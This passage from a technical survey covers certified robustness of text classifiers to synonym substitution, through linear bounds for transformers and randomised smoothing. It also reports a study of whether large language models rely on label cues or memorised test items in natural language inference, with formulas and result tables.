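ℓ_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓℓ_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓu_y.

Suppose x lies in [1, 2], y = x − 1, and the network computes xy − x. Interval arithmetic puts xy in [0, 2] and x in [1, 2], so it bounds the result by [−2, 1]. The linear bounds on xy are y ≤ xy ≤ x + y − 1. Replacing y with x − 1 gives x − 1 ≤ xy ≤ 2x − 2, and subtracting x puts the result between −1 and x − 2. Since x is at most 2, the result lies in [−1, 0], which is the exact range and a third as wide as the one from interval arithmetic.

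Softmax also involves exponentials and a division. The method bounds the exponential between two straight lines. It treats the division as multiplication by 1/y and bounds 1/y with straight lines too.

These calculations can become slow because every position in a transformer depends on every other. Tracing each output position back to each input position requires a matrix for every pair of positions, or 484 for a 22-word input. At attention layers, Shi and colleagues instead carry the bounds forward as functions of only the changed words, which takes one matrix per position. They trace backwards through the other layers, where this gives tighter bounds with an acceptable amount of computation.

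The resulting certificate differs from a synonym certificate. It guarantees that the label stays the same as long as the vectors of certain chosen words move no further than a distance ε from their original values. If ε is small, the region within that distance may contain no other word, in which case the proof covers no actual change of wording. If ε is large enough to include the synonyms, the region may also include unrelated words or opposites. Shi and colleagues report that their bounds are much tighter than interval bounds and that they reflect which words matter in sentiment analysis. Their paper is evidence that proofs for attention layers are possible, but it gives no figure comparable to the 72.4% certified accuracy on SNLI.

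### Randomised smoothing

Ye and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from the original network. The classifier makes many random versions of a text, runs the network on each, and chooses the most common label. This requires only the network's outputs, not bounds calculated inside it, so the network's depth and the way it splits words don't matter.

Each word x has a set Pₓ of up to 100 related words from which the random replacements come. This set is larger than the set of synonyms available to the attacker. If two synonyms have nearly the same related words, swapping one for the other hardly changes the random versions and so hardly changes the vote. Ye and colleagues measure the overlap as

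qₓ = min |Pₓ ∩ Pₓ′| / |Pₓ|, taken over all synonyms x′ of x.

If the attacker may replace every word, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where the product runs over the n words of the text. In the worst case, the correct label loses this much and its closest rival gains as much. The answer is therefore safe if

share for the correct label − share for the runner-up > 2q_X.

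Suppose a hypothesis has three replaceable words with an overlap of 0.9 each, and its other words have no synonyms. Then q_X = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so the correct label must lead by more than 2q_X = 0.542. If the correct label has a share of 0.85 and the runner-up has 0.10, the lead is 0.75, which is enough. With five such words, the required lead rises to about 0.82, and the same shares no longer certify the prediction.

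There are too many random versions to run the network on all of them, so the method estimates the shares from a sample. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance of error, such as 1%, that the user sets in advance. It covers the voting classifier but not the original BERT network, which remains as vulnerable as before.

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the film-review test examples with BERT, whereas ordinary BERT was 20.1% accurate under attack. With a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16%, slightly more than the 79.74% they measured for Jia and colleagues' interval method. (Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% for a convolutional network, but the two teams used different synonym lists.) On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified only 24.92% and the interval method 14.00%, so good results on one dataset are a poor guide to results on another.

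The number of related words has to be a compromise. With 20 per word, the smoothed convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.47% but a certified accuracy of 65.58%, because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.54%, close to the certified accuracy of 65.13%, because the random versions had lost much of their meaning.

The three kinds of certificate compare as follows:

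| Method | What stays the same, and when | Network | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | The label, for every combination of permitted synonyms | Decomposable attention model and other small networks | SNLI, film reviews |
| Linear bounds, Shi and colleagues | The label, while the vectors of chosen words stay within a set distance | Transformers | Sentiment analysis |
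| Smoothing, Ye and colleagues | The majority vote, for every combination of permitted synonyms, with a small chance of error | Any, including BERT | Film and Amazon reviews |

Smoothing may suit SNLI less well than film reviews. Ye and colleagues illustrate the method by changing a story "for young girls" into one "for boyish ladies". In SNLI, such a replacement could change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. But short hypotheses have an advantage, since fewer words make q_X smaller. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger. The same method could in principle certify a prompted language model, because it needs only the model's answers, but each randomly altered input would require another call to the model.

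### Accuracy after words are removed

The decomposable attention model often gave the same answer after most of a sentence was removed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for similar behaviour in eight large language models, using MultiNLI and several other datasets, but not SNLI.

They removed all the nouns or all the verbs from both sentences, shuffled the words, or left out the premise. They then calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each system kept:

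R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the ordinary pairs, s_pert is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. An R of 100 means no loss, and 0 means accuracy no better than chance. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 = 72.

Altered text also makes some language models favour one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs when their nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs from its score on each pair, then choosing the label with the highest result. The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 return no scores, so their results are uncorrected and may be too low.

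The comparison dataset is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers had to find hypotheses that fooled strong classifiers. Those hypotheses are therefore less likely to contain label cues. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MultiNLI, clean | R without nouns | R with words shuffled | ANLI, clean | R without nouns | R with words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | not reported | 56.1% | 24 | not reported |
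| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 46 | 75.2% | 29 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 52 | 61.6% | 19 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 52 | 51.4% | 14 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 32 | 55.6% | 25 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 46 | 71.4% | 26 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 42 | 57.7% | 25 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | not reported | 63.6% | 23 | not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | not reported | 77.9% | 38 | not reported |

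Without nouns, every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% of its advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. RoBERTa kept the most on MultiNLI, at 72%, and the highest figure for a language model was 70%. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the two OLMo models differ by two points.

The basic decomposable attention model would have an R of 100 on shuffled words, because it ignores their order. The language models lost about half or more of their advantage, which is further evidence that they use word order.

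Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. It kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, and its clean accuracy was higher on ANLI. These results come from one model tested on the first 400 items of each dataset, without the correction for favoured labels, so they cannot show that reasoning models in general behave differently.

### Shortcuts or memorised test items

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised its test pairs from their training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared this explanation with the alternative that removing nouns leaves cues to the label in the text.

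The training text of the OLMo models is public, so an earlier version of it could be searched directly for the premises of the test pairs. The search found the premises of 21% of the MultiNLI pairs and more than 70% of the pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI. If having a premise in the training text made answers more robust, ANLI should have been the more robust dataset. A comparison of pairs with found and unfound premises, across 80 combinations of model, dataset and alteration, gave only seven statistically reliable differences, when about four would be expected by chance, and they went in both directions. The search could find only exact copies, so it can't rule out that the training text contained the pairs in another form.

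Madaan and colleagues reached a similar result for SNLI itself. They trained two Llama-style models from scratch and found that overlap between SNLI and the training text did not inflate the scores.

The evidence for cues on MultiNLI is mixed. Following Gururangan and colleagues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separated easy pairs, which a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right, from hard ones. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. With everything except nouns and verbs removed, including words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on easy pairs. Qwen and the smaller OLMo showed the same reversal, but the other five models showed no consistent pattern, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed.

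A set of 368 new pairs gave clearer results. The premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs they followed the MultiNLI instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the set includes only pairs where their labels matched the intended ones.

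The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the cue-free pairs. The table shows how much of the language models' advantage over guessing remained on the cue-free pairs.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
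| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

All eight models, including Grok, kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs when the nouns were removed. The order reversed in all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, which removes negations and other function words. Memorisation cannot explain either result. The reversal also counts against the idea that cue-free pairs are simply more fragile.

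The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. With so few pairs, DeepSeek's small gap, 53 against 49, could be due to chance. Language models wrote the hypotheses, and Proebsting and Poliak found stronger cues in machine-written hypotheses than in human-written ones.

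All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the unaltered cue-free pairs, so even if they benefit from the known cues, they can draw these inferences without them. Cues probably help the models at least as much on SNLI as on MultiNLI, since simple hypothesis-only classifiers score 67% on SNLI and about 54% on MultiNLI. Testing this would require altering SNLI pairs in the same way.

A model can also answer correctly after the evidence is removed because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions whose wording gives few clues to the answer. On a measure unaffected by a model's bias towards one answer, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. Most of these models have evidently learned enough biology to answer many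 of the questions without the evidence.
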